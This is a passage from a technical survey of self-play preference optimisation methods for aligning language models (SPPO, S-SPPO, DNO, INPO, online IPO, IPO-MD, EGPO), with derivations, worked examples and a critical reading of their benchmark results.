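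If the regression were run to completion, η would determine how far the policy moves. In these experiments it isn't, so η mostly scales the gradient, and optimisers such as Adam largely undo that scaling. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. The convergence guarantee for SPPO assumes an exact fit in every round and a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so it doesn't cover these experiments.

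With a small η, the model could fit the regression targets but would learn very slowly. With η = 1, the best of the five responses has a target of 0.4, or less than 0.001 per token for a 500-token response. The model would hardly change in each round of sampling and comparisons, and Wu and colleagues ran only three rounds.

The policy-gradient view also explains why a bad estimate of log Z_t may do little harm. At the start of a round, π_θ equals π_t, so the constant is only a baseline and doesn't affect the expected gradient. Wu and colleagues argue that the estimate therefore needn't be exact.

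This argument fails when the learner keeps only the best and worst responses, but 1/2 may then be better than the accurate value. For the five ranked responses, the sample estimate of log Z_t is 898, which would give the best response a target of +1.6 and the worst a target of −798. Nearly all the training signal would then go into making bad responses less likely. Using η/2 instead gives both targets the same magnitude.

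The optimiser's rescaling may also explain why SPPO did almost as well with win rates estimated from two responses as from five. Targets can't exceed 250 in size with two responses or 400 with five, but the optimiser largely undoes a uniform reduction.

### SPPO's results in 2024

Wu and colleagues trained two models on 60,000 prompts, with PairRM as the only oracle. They also trained Mistral-7B on the same kind of data with two other losses: direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which fits the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to a fixed number. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

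| | SPPO, Llama-3-8B | SPPO, Mistral-7B | DPO, Mistral-7B | IPO, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.92% | 17.11% | 17.11% | 17.11% |
| Round 1 | 31.73% | 24.79% | 23.81% | 23.78% |
| Round 2 | 35.15% | 26.89% | 24.23% | 21.08% |
| Round 3 | 38.77% | 28.53% | 22.30% | 20.06% |

In 2024 these were strong results for models of this size. Llama 3 70B Instruct, almost nine times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model, scored 34.4%. But the advantage over DPO is smaller than the table suggests. Another group publicly released a DPO model trained from the same Mistral model, also using PairRM, and it scored 26.39%, about two points below SPPO. The DPO model's answers averaged 2,736 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO.

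SPPO also did less damage than DPO to other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Mistral's accuracy was 41.9% before training, 32.3% after three rounds of DPO and 42.7% after three rounds of SPPO.

The result that fits the theory least well is that the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model when PairRM itself was the judge. SPPO had therefore not found an equilibrium of PairRM's preferences. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers, which is plausible since IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters. If so, SPPO did better with GPT-4 as the judge because it followed PairRM's preferences less closely, not because it got nearer to their equilibrium.

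### Correcting overconfident win rates

SPPO turns errors in the estimated win rates directly into targets, so PairRM's overconfidence about near-identical responses pushes their probabilities hard in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable, and their method, S-SPPO, reduces the target when the two responses have similar meanings:

P̂_c = 1/2 + (1 − S) (P̂ − 1/2).

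S is the cosine similarity between the two responses' vectors from a separate text encoder, with negative values set to zero. If P̂ = 0.9 and S = 0.95, the corrected win rate is 0.52. At SPPO's step size of 1,000, the target falls from 400 to 20. The correction changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, so the optimiser's rescaling doesn't undo it the way it would undo a uniform reduction.

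S-SPPO also penalizes the policy when its internal representations of the two responses are too similar. Chen and colleagues worry that with many targets close to zero, the network could stop distinguishing between responses.

The S-SPPO experiments used the same starting models, prompts and oracle as SPPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, S-SPPO raised the length-corrected win rate from SPPO's 38.77% to 40.95% for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.53% to 30.84% for Mistral-7B. The paper's claim that S-SPPO doubled Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate uses an uncorrected starting figure of 14.72%. The corrected starting figure is 17.11%.

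An ablation with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge tested the two changes separately on Llama-3-8B:

| Version | Length-corrected win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|
| SPPO | 44.79% |
| With corrected win rates | 46.16% |
| With the representation penalty | 45.20% |
| With both | 47.46% |

These gains are modest for a benchmark with 805 prompts. The trend over rounds is better evidence that S-SPPO is more stable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, SPPO's score with Llama-3-8B fell from 31.0 to 29.8 between the first and third rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. These differences are also small, but the pattern is the same on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

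The correction also changes the game, and may change its equilibrium. An equilibrium still exists, because similarity is the same in both directions and so the corrected probabilities of y beating y' and y' beating y still add up to 1. In the three-response example, if the encoder rated a and b as 90% similar and c as unrelated to both, a's winning margin over b would shrink from 0.4 to 0.04, and c's share of the equilibrium would fall from 44% to 7%. This is an improvement if a and b are equivalent and the oracle's preference between them is noise. But an encoder can also rate two texts as very similar when they differ in one decisive word, such as a "not" in medical advice, and in that case the correction is a mistake.

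### Comparing pairs so that Z cancels

DNO doesn't have to approximate Z_t, because it trains on the difference between two responses, in which Z_t cancels. Writing ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log [π(y)/π_t(y)], the exact update satisfies

[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y')]/η = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t).

Wu and colleagues describe a similar method, REBEL (also from 2024), which fits the difference between log-ratios to the difference between win rates using a squared error. Rosset and colleagues instead pass both sides through the logistic function σ and minimise the cross-entropy

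−z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ),

where z = σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)) and ẑ = σ([ℓ(y) − ℓ(y')]/η). The loss is lowest when ẑ = z, which is when the equation holds.

For a and b in the example, the win rates differ by 0.55 − 0.375 = 0.175, so z = 0.544. This differs from the probability that a beats b, which is 0.9. Within a round, each response has a single score, its win rate against π_t, so the scores can't form a cycle. Cycles appear only across rounds, as the scores change with π_t. A loss that looks like Bradley-Terry is therefore compatible with cyclic preferences, as long as the learner re-estimates the win rates every round.

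The correct difference between two responses' log-ratios doesn't depend on which model wrote them. DNO can therefore train on responses from other models, unlike ordinary policy gradient methods, which need responses from the policy being trained. The win rates must still be measured against π_t.

The disadvantage is that a pair fixes only the difference between its two log-ratios. If both fall by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, so training can lower the preferred response's probability as long as the rejected one's falls further. With enough pairs per prompt, this couldn't happen because probabilities must add up to 1, but a language model trains on only a few of its possible responses. Wu and colleagues prefer separate targets for this reason. They cite evidence that the DPO loss mainly lowers the rejected response's probability and barely changes the preferred one's.

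### From DNO to repeated DPO

The practical version of DNO, which Rosset and colleagues used for their experiments, differs considerably from this regression. In each round, it samples several responses from the current policy and adds a response from a stronger model, the teacher. It estimates each response's win rate as the fraction of yes answers in comparisons with the others. It then keeps only pairs with a large difference in win rate and trains on them with the DPO loss

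−log σ(β [ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The reference policy for ℓ is π_t, so the reference changes every round.

Adding the teacher changes the estimated win rates. With five responses from the policy π_t and one from the teacher, each policy response is compared with four others from π_t and one from the teacher. If the teacher always wins, a response with a true win rate of 0.6 against π_t gets an estimate of 0.48 on average. This barely affects the order of the policy's own responses, because all their estimates fall in the same way. The larger effect is that the teacher's response often becomes the preferred one in a pair, so the policy learns to imitate it.

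The DPO loss is the cross-entropy with z = 1. But win rates differ by at most 1, so z can't exceed σ(1) = 0.73. To bring z closer to 1, Rosset and colleagues multiply the win rates by a constant c and replace 1/η in ẑ with c/η, which leaves the exact update unchanged. For two responses whose win rates differ by 0.5, c = 9 makes z about 0.99. For a difference of 0.05, c would have to be about 92 to reach the same z. A larger c weakens their bound on the error from limited data, so they discard pairs with small differences instead.

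Setting z to exactly 1 still has drawbacks. The regression has a definite answer for every pair, but widening the gap between ℓ(y⁺) and ℓ(y⁻) always lowers the DPO loss, so how far the policy moves depends on when training stops, as in SPPO. A pair with win rates of 0.95 and 0.05 also gets the same loss as one with 0.75 and 0.25.

| Part of the theory | In the practical version |
|---|---|
| Z_t cancels | Still true |
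| Targets depend on win rates against the current policy | Only the ranking matters, and the opponents include the teacher |
| Larger differences in win rate produce larger changes in probability | Lost, because every pair has the same target |
| Each policy beats the one before it | True only if training comes close enough to the exact update |
| The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium | Unused, because the algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data |

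Training may not be approaching an equilibrium even if each policy beats the one before it. In the three-response example, the best responses form a cycle, and every policy in it beats its predecessor at least 70% of the time.

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues used this procedure to raise the length-corrected win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2, the best result for a model of its size at the time. However, GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge in the benchmark, and GPT-4 also supplied the teacher responses and preferences used in training. The gain could come from better answers, from learning to write like GPT-4, or from both.

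### An independent test of DNO

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented practical DNO and tested its main design choices. Their experiments, run in 2024, used GPT-4o as the teacher. For each prompt, GPT-4o scored five responses from the policy and one of its own from 0 to 6 in a single query. Responses scoring at least 5 could be preferred, usually over responses at least two points lower. A one-point difference was enough when a policy response beat the teacher's.

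Their oracle therefore returned scores, not pairwise preferences, so the experiment tests DNO as a training recipe without testing how it handles cycles.

The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The fixed-data DPO model was trained once on an existing dataset. These win rates aren't comparable with the 2024 results above because the opponent and judge are different.

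| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Fixed-data DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.71% | 39.01% | 41.57% | 45.32% | 37.02% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.77% | 9.94% | 13.62% | 18.44% | 7.05% |

After training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.40%. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, despite the correction for length. Llama's answers grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters on average, and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506. Llama also improved in every round against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, but Mistral's win rate fell slightly in the third.

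The number of responses sampled from the policy made almost no difference. In a separate set of Llama runs, the final win rates stayed within 2.1 points of each other:

| Sampled responses per prompt | Length-corrected win rate | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.90% | 6,733 |
| 3 | 45.96% | 28,346 |
| 5 | 43.90% | 68,524 |
| 7 | 44.15% | 68,819 |

With one sampled response, the only possible pair is that response and the teacher's. That run therefore has nothing like an estimate of a win rate against the current policy, yet it did as well as the others, with about a tenth as many training pairs as the five-response run. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DNO works because it approximates the self-play update. Raising the minimum score difference from one to five points also changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points, although it cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

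The teacher's responses mattered more. Removing them lowered the length-corrected win rate from 43.90% to 36.97%, erasing more than half of the gain over the starting model, and DNO then did about as well as fixed-data DPO. But always preferring the teacher's response was worse still, at 35.17%, so it also helped to prefer the policy's own responses when they scored higher. By the third round, GPT-4o scored Llama's responses higher on average than its own.

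These effects depend heavily on the length correction. Without it, removing the teacher lowered the win rate by only 0.9 points, and always preferring the teacher slightly raised it. The full version's answers averaged 5,324 characters, twice the length of those from the version without the teacher. Tsai and colleagues note that they haven't validated the correction for answers this long.

In other runs, the scorer was a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained, instead of GPT-4o. This preserved 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral, so the scoring doesn't need a proprietary model. But GPT-4o was still the judge, and there is no record of which model wrote the teacher's responses in those runs. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, scored the training data, judged the benchmark and was one of the two opponents. Language models tend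 to prefer text like their own, so part of the measured gain may come from the trained models writing more like GPT-4o.

Every result comes from a single training run. The experiment on score differences used separate code, and its run with the standard two-point minimum reached 37.72%, compared with 43.90% for full DNO in the other ablations. Differences in implementation or chance can therefore shift the result by about six points, nearly as much as removing the teacher does. Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama with SPPO, and it scored 31.28%, slightly below the starting model. They tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion about SPPO from that run.

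## Pairwise losses that need no win-rate estimate

DNO cancels the normalising constant by comparing two responses, but each of its targets still contains two win rates against the current policy. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues, also removes the win rates. It draws two responses from the current policy, queries the oracle for the better one, and fits the difference between their log-ratios, winner minus loser, to the constant η/2. Surprisingly, the result can match the self-play update, which depends on the size of a response's lead, even though narrow and overwhelming wins get the same target.

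### Replacing the win rates with a constant

The derivation is easiest without the KL penalty. Let ℓ(y) = log [π(y)/π_t(y)] and h(y, y') = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'). The self-play update gives h(y, y') = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] for every pair, so it is the one policy that brings this loss to zero:

L(π) = E[(h(y, y') − η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)])²],

where y and y' are independent draws from π_t. INPO minimises a different loss,

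L_INPO(π) = E[(h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)²],

where y⁺ is the response the oracle preferred and y⁻ is the other one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two losses differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on π, so they have the same minimiser.

Multiplying out the squares shows why. Swapping two responses only changes the sign of h, so the average of h² is the same in both losses. The squared targets don't involve π at all. That leaves the cross terms. In the first loss, the cross term is

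−2η E[(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'))(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t))] = −4η E[ℓ(y)(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)],

because y and y' are independent and the average win rate of π_t's own responses is 1/2.

In the INPO loss, the cross term is −η E[h(y⁺, y⁻)]. A response y contributes +ℓ(y) to h when it wins and −ℓ(y) when it loses, so its average contribution against a given opponent y' is ℓ(y)[2P(y ≻ y') − 1]. Averaging over opponents drawn from π_t replaces P(y ≻ y') with P(y ≻ π_t). The other response in the pair contributes the same amount on average, so the total is again −4η E[ℓ(y)(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)].

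The three-response example with π_t = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) confirms this. Suppose a candidate policy has a log-ratio of 1 for a and 0 for b and c. Normalising the policy would add the same constant to all three log-ratios, which would not change h. Only pairs with exactly one a contribute, and the pairs a–b and a–c each occur a quarter of the time.

- In the first loss, a's win rate exceeds b's by 0.175 and c's by 0.025. The cross term is −2η × 0.25 × (0.175 + 0.025) = −0.1η.
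- In the INPO loss, a beats b 90% of the time, so h(y⁺, y⁻) averages 0.8 on that pair. It beats c only 30% of the time, which gives an average of −0.4. The cross term is −η × 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.4) = −0.1η.

The complete losses are 0.5 − 0.1η + 0.0106η² and 0.5 − 0.1η + 0.25η².

The result seems stranger when each pair is considered separately. The table gives the average INPO target for the difference between two log-ratios, and the difference the self-play update requires.

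| Difference | Average INPO target | Self-play update |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) | +0.4η | +0.175η |
| ℓ(b) − ℓ(c) | +0.3η | −0.15η |
| ℓ(a) − ℓ(c) | −0.2η | +0.025η |

Two of the three have opposite signs. But no policy can meet all the targets in the middle column, because if ℓ(a) is 0.4η above ℓ(b) and ℓ(b) is 0.3η above ℓ(c), then ℓ(a) must be 0.7η above ℓ(c). When the pairs occur as often as π_t produces them, the least-squares fit to these targets is exactly the right-hand column.

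A reward model's scores depend on which policy generated the pairs. INPO uses this dependence by drawing new pairs from the current policy in every round.

The KL penalty changes only the definition of ℓ, which becomes

ℓ(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) − ητ log π_ref(y).

The rest of the proof is the same, and the minimiser is the penalised self-play update.

### What the proof relies on

The proof needs a squared loss. With the logistic loss of DPO, the same pairs lead to a different policy. At the minimum of that loss, the average of σ(β[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y')]) over opponents y' from π_t equals P(y ≻ π_t), which amounts to fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the win rates. If all the preferences are close to 1/2, σ is nearly a straight line with slope 1/4, and the result is close to the self-play update with η = 4/β. The results differ more when preferences are lopsided. With two responses and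 P(y ≻ y') = 0.9, the squared loss gives a log-ratio difference of 0.4η, while the logistic loss gives 0.55η at the matching β. If y always wins, the squared loss gives a difference of 0.5η, but no finite difference minimizes the logistic loss.

The proof also requires h to be a difference of two terms, each depending on only one response. This holds automatically when h is built from log-probabilities, but clipping h to stabilise training would violate the condition.

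Finally, y and y' must be independent draws from π_t. Practical systems violate this condition more often than the others, and it also determines which opponent the learner trains against.

### The pairs determine the opponent

If both responses come from another policy μ, the proof still holds with μ in place of π_t, and the regression fits win rates against μ.

Suppose the learner in the example draws its pairs uniformly from a, b and c instead of from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Against a uniform opponent, a has a win rate of 0.567, and b and c each have a win rate of 0.467. Training would therefore raise a by the same amount relative to b and to c, and leave the odds between b and c unchanged. The correct update raises c relative to b by 0.15η. Even a policy that started at the equilibrium would move away from it, towards a.

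A fixed dataset has the same effect. The original, offline version of IPO uses a constant target on pairs collected in advance from a policy μ. Its solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ), which is the best penalised reply to μ. A policy other than μ may beat this solution easily.

So does pairing each of the policy's responses with one from a stronger model, because the labels then reflect win rates against that model.

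Within a round, though, INPO doesn't need new pairs after every gradient step. The network moves away from π_t as it trains, but its target is still the update from π_t, so pairs sampled from π_t remain the right data until the round ends.

### The noise moves into the regression

Zhang and colleagues say INPO bypasses calculating win rates, and suggest that this may prevent the damage that estimation errors cause in other methods. INPO does skip averaging several answers before training, but each label is still the answer to one query about one random opponent, so the network has to do the averaging.

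In the example, the INPO loss is 0.25η² at the start of a round, when h is zero, and the exact self-play update lowers it only to 0.239η². The remaining 96% of the initial loss is noise that no policy can fit in expectation.

The first gradient step makes the same point. Without a KL penalty, one pair changes the weights in the direction

η[∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

This is the policy gradient from a single comparison with a baseline of 1/2 and an update on both responses, so it is just as noisy.

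The losses are equivalent when averaged over all possible pairs. On a finite dataset, a large network can partly memorise which response happened to win, particularly if it is trained for several passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of finite samples to future work.

SPPO still has the right target when its win-rate estimates are noisy but unbiased. INPO's advantages over SPPO are that it doesn't have to approximate log Z_t and that it needs only one query for two responses, while SPPO makes ten queries for five responses. INPO can therefore spread the same number of queries over more prompts, which helps as long as new prompts are easy to get.

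INPO does share DNO's weakness that training can lower the winner's probability along with the loser's.

### INPO's experiments

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses, used the knockout tournament described earlier to find the best and the worst, and trained on those two rather than on independent pairs. If the worst beat the best in the final comparison, they discarded the pair.

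Training on the best and worst of eight responses instead of independent pairs changes what the regression fits. Suppose the judge ranks all responses consistently and without error. With independent pairs, the initial push on a response is proportional to its win rate minus 1/2. With the best and worst of eight, the push per training pair is 2.4 times as large for a response with a win rate of 0.9, and about half as large for one with a win rate of 0.6. The direction is still sensible, but the sizes no longer match the self-play update.

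The final check also removes some of the evidence about cycles. For example, a smaller tournament might have a, two copies of b, and c, with a judge that always gives the majority verdict. If the first round pairs a with b and b with c, a finishes as the best response and c as the worst. But c beats a, so the learner discards the pair of a and c.

The experiments started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and ran for three rounds, with new prompts in each. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes and chose η = 200, which makes the target log-ratio difference 100 for each pair. That is a very large change for a round of training with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. As with SPPO, η probably served more to scale the gradient than to set how far the policy moved.

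They set the penalty so that ητ = 1/3, which makes τ about 0.0017. With a penalty this weak, one extra percentage point of win rate would multiply a response's odds at equilibrium, relative to the reference policy, by about 400. Removing the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by only one point.

The table shows the results from 2024. The oracle was either an 8-billion-parameter preference model, which compares two responses directly, or a Bradley-Terry reward model. Iterative DPO runs DPO on new responses in each round. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

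| Method | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 14.1 points with the preference model as the oracle and by 9.3 points with a reward model. A reward model's preferences never form a cycle, so cyclic preferences can't explain most of INPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues read the further gain from the preference model as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. The gain could equally come from a more accurate judge, since they also note that the preference model scores higher on RewardBench.

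DPO's gradient fades as the gap between the two responses widens, while INPO's stays large until the gap approaches 100. INPO may therefore have changed the policy more than DPO did in the same number of steps. The benchmark scores alone can't settle this, but a comparison at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help.

The comparison with SPPO is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in their loss, selection of pairs and use of a KL penalty. The penalty isn't the main reason for the gap, because INPO still reached 41.6% without it. Tuning could be the main reason, since Zhang and colleagues searched for a good step size for INPO but report no similar search for SPPO, which they ran using its public code.

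Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the loss alone produced the ten-point difference. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recasts several of these algorithms as a game in which one player learns a reward that separates preferred from rejected responses and the other learns a policy that earns it. In this framework, SPPO and INPO have the same objective, including the penalty on the squared reward, except that INPO adds the KL constraint. Iterative DPO has a different objective.

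Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF. Their method's lead over SPPO shrank to 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 (41.8% against 39.2%) and 4.6 on Arena-Hard (42.5% against 37.9%). SPPO's 39.2% is close to the 38.77% that Wu and colleagues reported for their own Llama-3-8B, which suggests that SPPO was working properly here. The much larger gap from the other starting model therefore looks less like a general property of the two algorithms.

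INPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Claude 3 Opus, a far stronger model at the time, by 42.6% to 40.5%. On Arena-Hard, Opus led by 60.4% to 37.8%. AlpacaEval 2 scores evidently reflected something other than general ability, so a gain on that benchmark alone would be weak evidence, but INPO improved on all three benchmarks.

On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, INPO raised the fine-tuned model's average from 55.5 to 60.0, compared with 59.5 for SPPO and 58.8 for iterative DPO. When training started from the Instruct model, the average barely changed, from 57.8 to 57.9, and accuracy at following explicit instructions fell from 47.6 to 42.6.

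### Online IPO and IPO-MD

An earlier method uses almost the same loss but never solves a round completely. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, took the offline IPO loss,

(log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] − 1/(2τ))²,

and replaced the fixed dataset with pairs drawn from the current policy at every gradient step. This is INPO's loss with η = 1/τ, the step size at which π_t drops out of the formula.

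Online IPO takes one small step on the loss and then samples new pairs, so the opponent changes along with the policy. If it minimised the loss completely before drawing new pairs, each round would jump to the best penalised reply to the last policy. In the three-response example with π_ref = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and τ = 0.1, the probability of a would go from 0.50 to 0.68, 0.31 and then 0.13, and would never settle at its equilibrium value of 0.44.

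The pairs determine the opponent, so training can stop only where the policy is the best penalised reply to itself, which is the penalised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues prove this and show that the expected gradient has the same direction as the self-play policy gradient of Munos and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues object that it remains unclear how effectively such an algorithm minimises its objective. The loss does change during training, because each step changes the distribution of the pairs.

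If the policy gradient and online IPO have the same expected gradient, they differ in practice in how noisy their gradient estimates are. The policy gradient trains on one response of each pair, while online IPO trains on both. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both responses lowers the variance. With binary answers and no KL penalty, the condition always holds, and the same calculation shows that the variance falls by at least half. With a penalty, or with an oracle that returns probabilities, the reduction depends on the policy and the preferences.

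Online DPO has no such equivalence. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two possible responses, online DPO stops at the penalised equilibrium only if the oracle is indifferent between them. When P(y ≻ y') = 0.9, online IPO settles at a log-ratio difference of 0.4/τ and online DPO at 2.2/τ. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, online DPO can instead stop at the usual RLHF solution.

IPO-MD, their second algorithm, samples both responses from the opponent policy used in Nash-MD, a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies with weight β on the reference. The regression therefore fits win rates against the mixture. Nash-MD samples only the opponent's response from this mixture. The two algorithms follow different gradients when β is above zero, but they stop at the same policy.

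That policy isn't quite the equilibrium of the original game. Calandriello and colleagues show that the mixture itself is an equilibrium of a game with the stronger penalty τ/(1 − β), which is 14% larger than τ when β = 0.125. In practice, IPO-MD samples the mixture with the same token-by-token approximation as Nash-MD.

Calandriello and colleagues tested the methods on summarising news articles, with a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. The preference model returned probabilities, so they removed label noise by weighting the loss for each order of the pair by its probability. They trained every method with three random seeds. For each pair of methods, PaLM 2 compared summaries from every seed of one with summaries from every seed of the other on 2,000 prompts.

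| Opponent | Win rate of online IPO | Win rate of IPO-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| RLHF with a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Online IPO won 51.5% of its comparisons with IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, so the mixture made no detectable difference. Munos and colleagues had found a larger benefit, but they trained only once per setting.

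The lead over Nash-MD fits the idea that training on both responses reduces noise. However, Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing τ = 1 for their two algorithms and τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD. The methods therefore had very different target equilibria, and we can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the penalty. DPO's best value was τ = 5. In theory, when preferences are near 1/2, DPO needs about four times IPO's τ to produce the same policy, so the tuned online DPO and online IPO may have had more similar targets than their formulas suggest.

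### Taking a trial step first

INPO and SPPO both require the learner to minimise a loss in each round before moving to the next. In practice, each minimisation stops early, and the errors carry over into later rounds. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, note that almost all earlier methods for this game have such an inner minimisation, and that making it more accurate takes more gradient steps.

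Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, replace each inner minimisation with a single gradient step, and they also change the update itself. EGPO first applies the penalised self-play update to get a trial policy, π_trial. It then goes back to π_t and updates again, using win rates against the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_trial)).

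The second update responds to the policy the opponent is moving toward, which counteracts ordinary self-play's drift away from the equilibrium. In the example without a penalty and with η = 1, the trial policy is (0.524, 0.220, 0.256), and its divergence from the equilibrium is 0.0970, up from 0.0944. The second update gives (0.520, 0.219, 0.261), and the divergence falls to 0.0919. Zhou and colleagues prove that in the penalised game with exact win rates, this divergence shrinks by a constant factor per round if the step is small enough.

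To make these updates from samples, EGPO separates the two jobs that a pair does in INPO. One distribution supplies the responses to train on, and another supplies the opponents. The constant target no longer works, because the pair's own comparison would give win rates against the wrong policy. The learner needs a third response and a second query:

1. Draw y and y' from a broad distribution, and an opponent y'' from π_t.
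2. Ask the oracle whether y beats y'' and whether y' beats y''. Write the answers as o and o', each 1 or 0.
3. Take one gradient step on (log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log [π(y')/π_ref(y')] − (o − o')/τ)². This gives the trial policy.
4. Return to the weights of π_t, draw new opponents from the trial policy, and take a gradient step from there.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the sampled gradient is unbiased, but it is still noisy. With binary answers and a shared opponent drawn from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the estimate of a's lead over c has a standard deviation of 0.75, while the true lead is 0.025.

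The theory requires y and y' to be sampled uniformly from all responses, so that one gradient step changes every response's log-probability by the right amount. Sampling pairs from the policy itself would give common responses larger changes, the same distortion that separates the plain policy gradient from the self-play update. Because uniformly random text is gibberish, Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current policy at a temperature of 2, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each position, and treat this as roughly uniform over meaningful responses. It is broader than ordinary sampling but surely far from uniform.

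The exact match between the gradient step and the theoretical update also assumes that each response has its own parameter. A language model shares its weights across all responses, so one step also changes many probabilities that it wasn't meant to change. EGPO removes the error from unfinished inner minimisations but not the error from shared weights.

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from a safety dataset. A second model of the same size was both the oracle and the judge, so the results measure success on the training objective. They ran each method for ten epochs and kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference policy. The one-step method in the table is self-play without the trial update. MPO (magnetic preference optimisation) is another algorithm for the penalised game.

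| Method | Best win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against this method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD with the pairwise loss | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| One-step self-play with the pairwise loss | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD with the policy gradient | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

The trial step seems to help a little. How the learner trains on its samples mattered far more, since the two implementations of Nash-MD differ by almost 18 points against the reference policy. That agrees with the results of Calandriello and colleagues, although the policy-gradient version came from a public library and could have been tuned less well for this task. EGPO leads, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it effectively uses two iterations for each update.

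They left out INPO because they consider it a minor modification of one-step self-play, and SPPO because it has no KL penalty. Their one-step method differs from INPO as Zhang and colleagues ran it, with the constant target, training on the best and worst of eight responses, and many gradient steps per round. The experiment therefore doesn't repeat the comparison between INPO and SPPO.

Zhou and colleagues also claim to have observed non-transitive preferences, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. These results are transitive, since MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy. All the trained policies in their results, together with the reference policy, can be ranked so that each beats every policy below it. An oracle can still have cycles between individual responses that disappear when averaged over prompts, but these matches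 between policies didn't require a method that can handle cycles.

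## How many rounds and queries reaching the equilibrium takes

Most of the language-model experiments described so far stopped after three rounds, where a round is one update of the policy. Theory gives some idea of how many rounds it takes to reach an equilibrium, but it treats rounds and queries separately. Most convergence theorems are stated in rounds and assume that every update is exact, which means assuming that the learner already knows all the win rates.

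In the three-response example, the learner can make all its queries at the start. With about 960 queries on each of the three pairs, or 2,900 in total, it can estimate every preference probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The equilibrium of the estimated table then has a duality gap of at most 0.1 in the true game, and the learner can compute it without further queries, regardless of the number of rounds. A language model has far too many pairs of responses to query them all in advance, so the learner has to make new queries in every round.

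### Guarantees for the average policy

For any rival π, one exact self-play update changes the rival's divergence from the current policy by

KL(π‖π_t) − KL(π‖π_{t+1}) = η P(π ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

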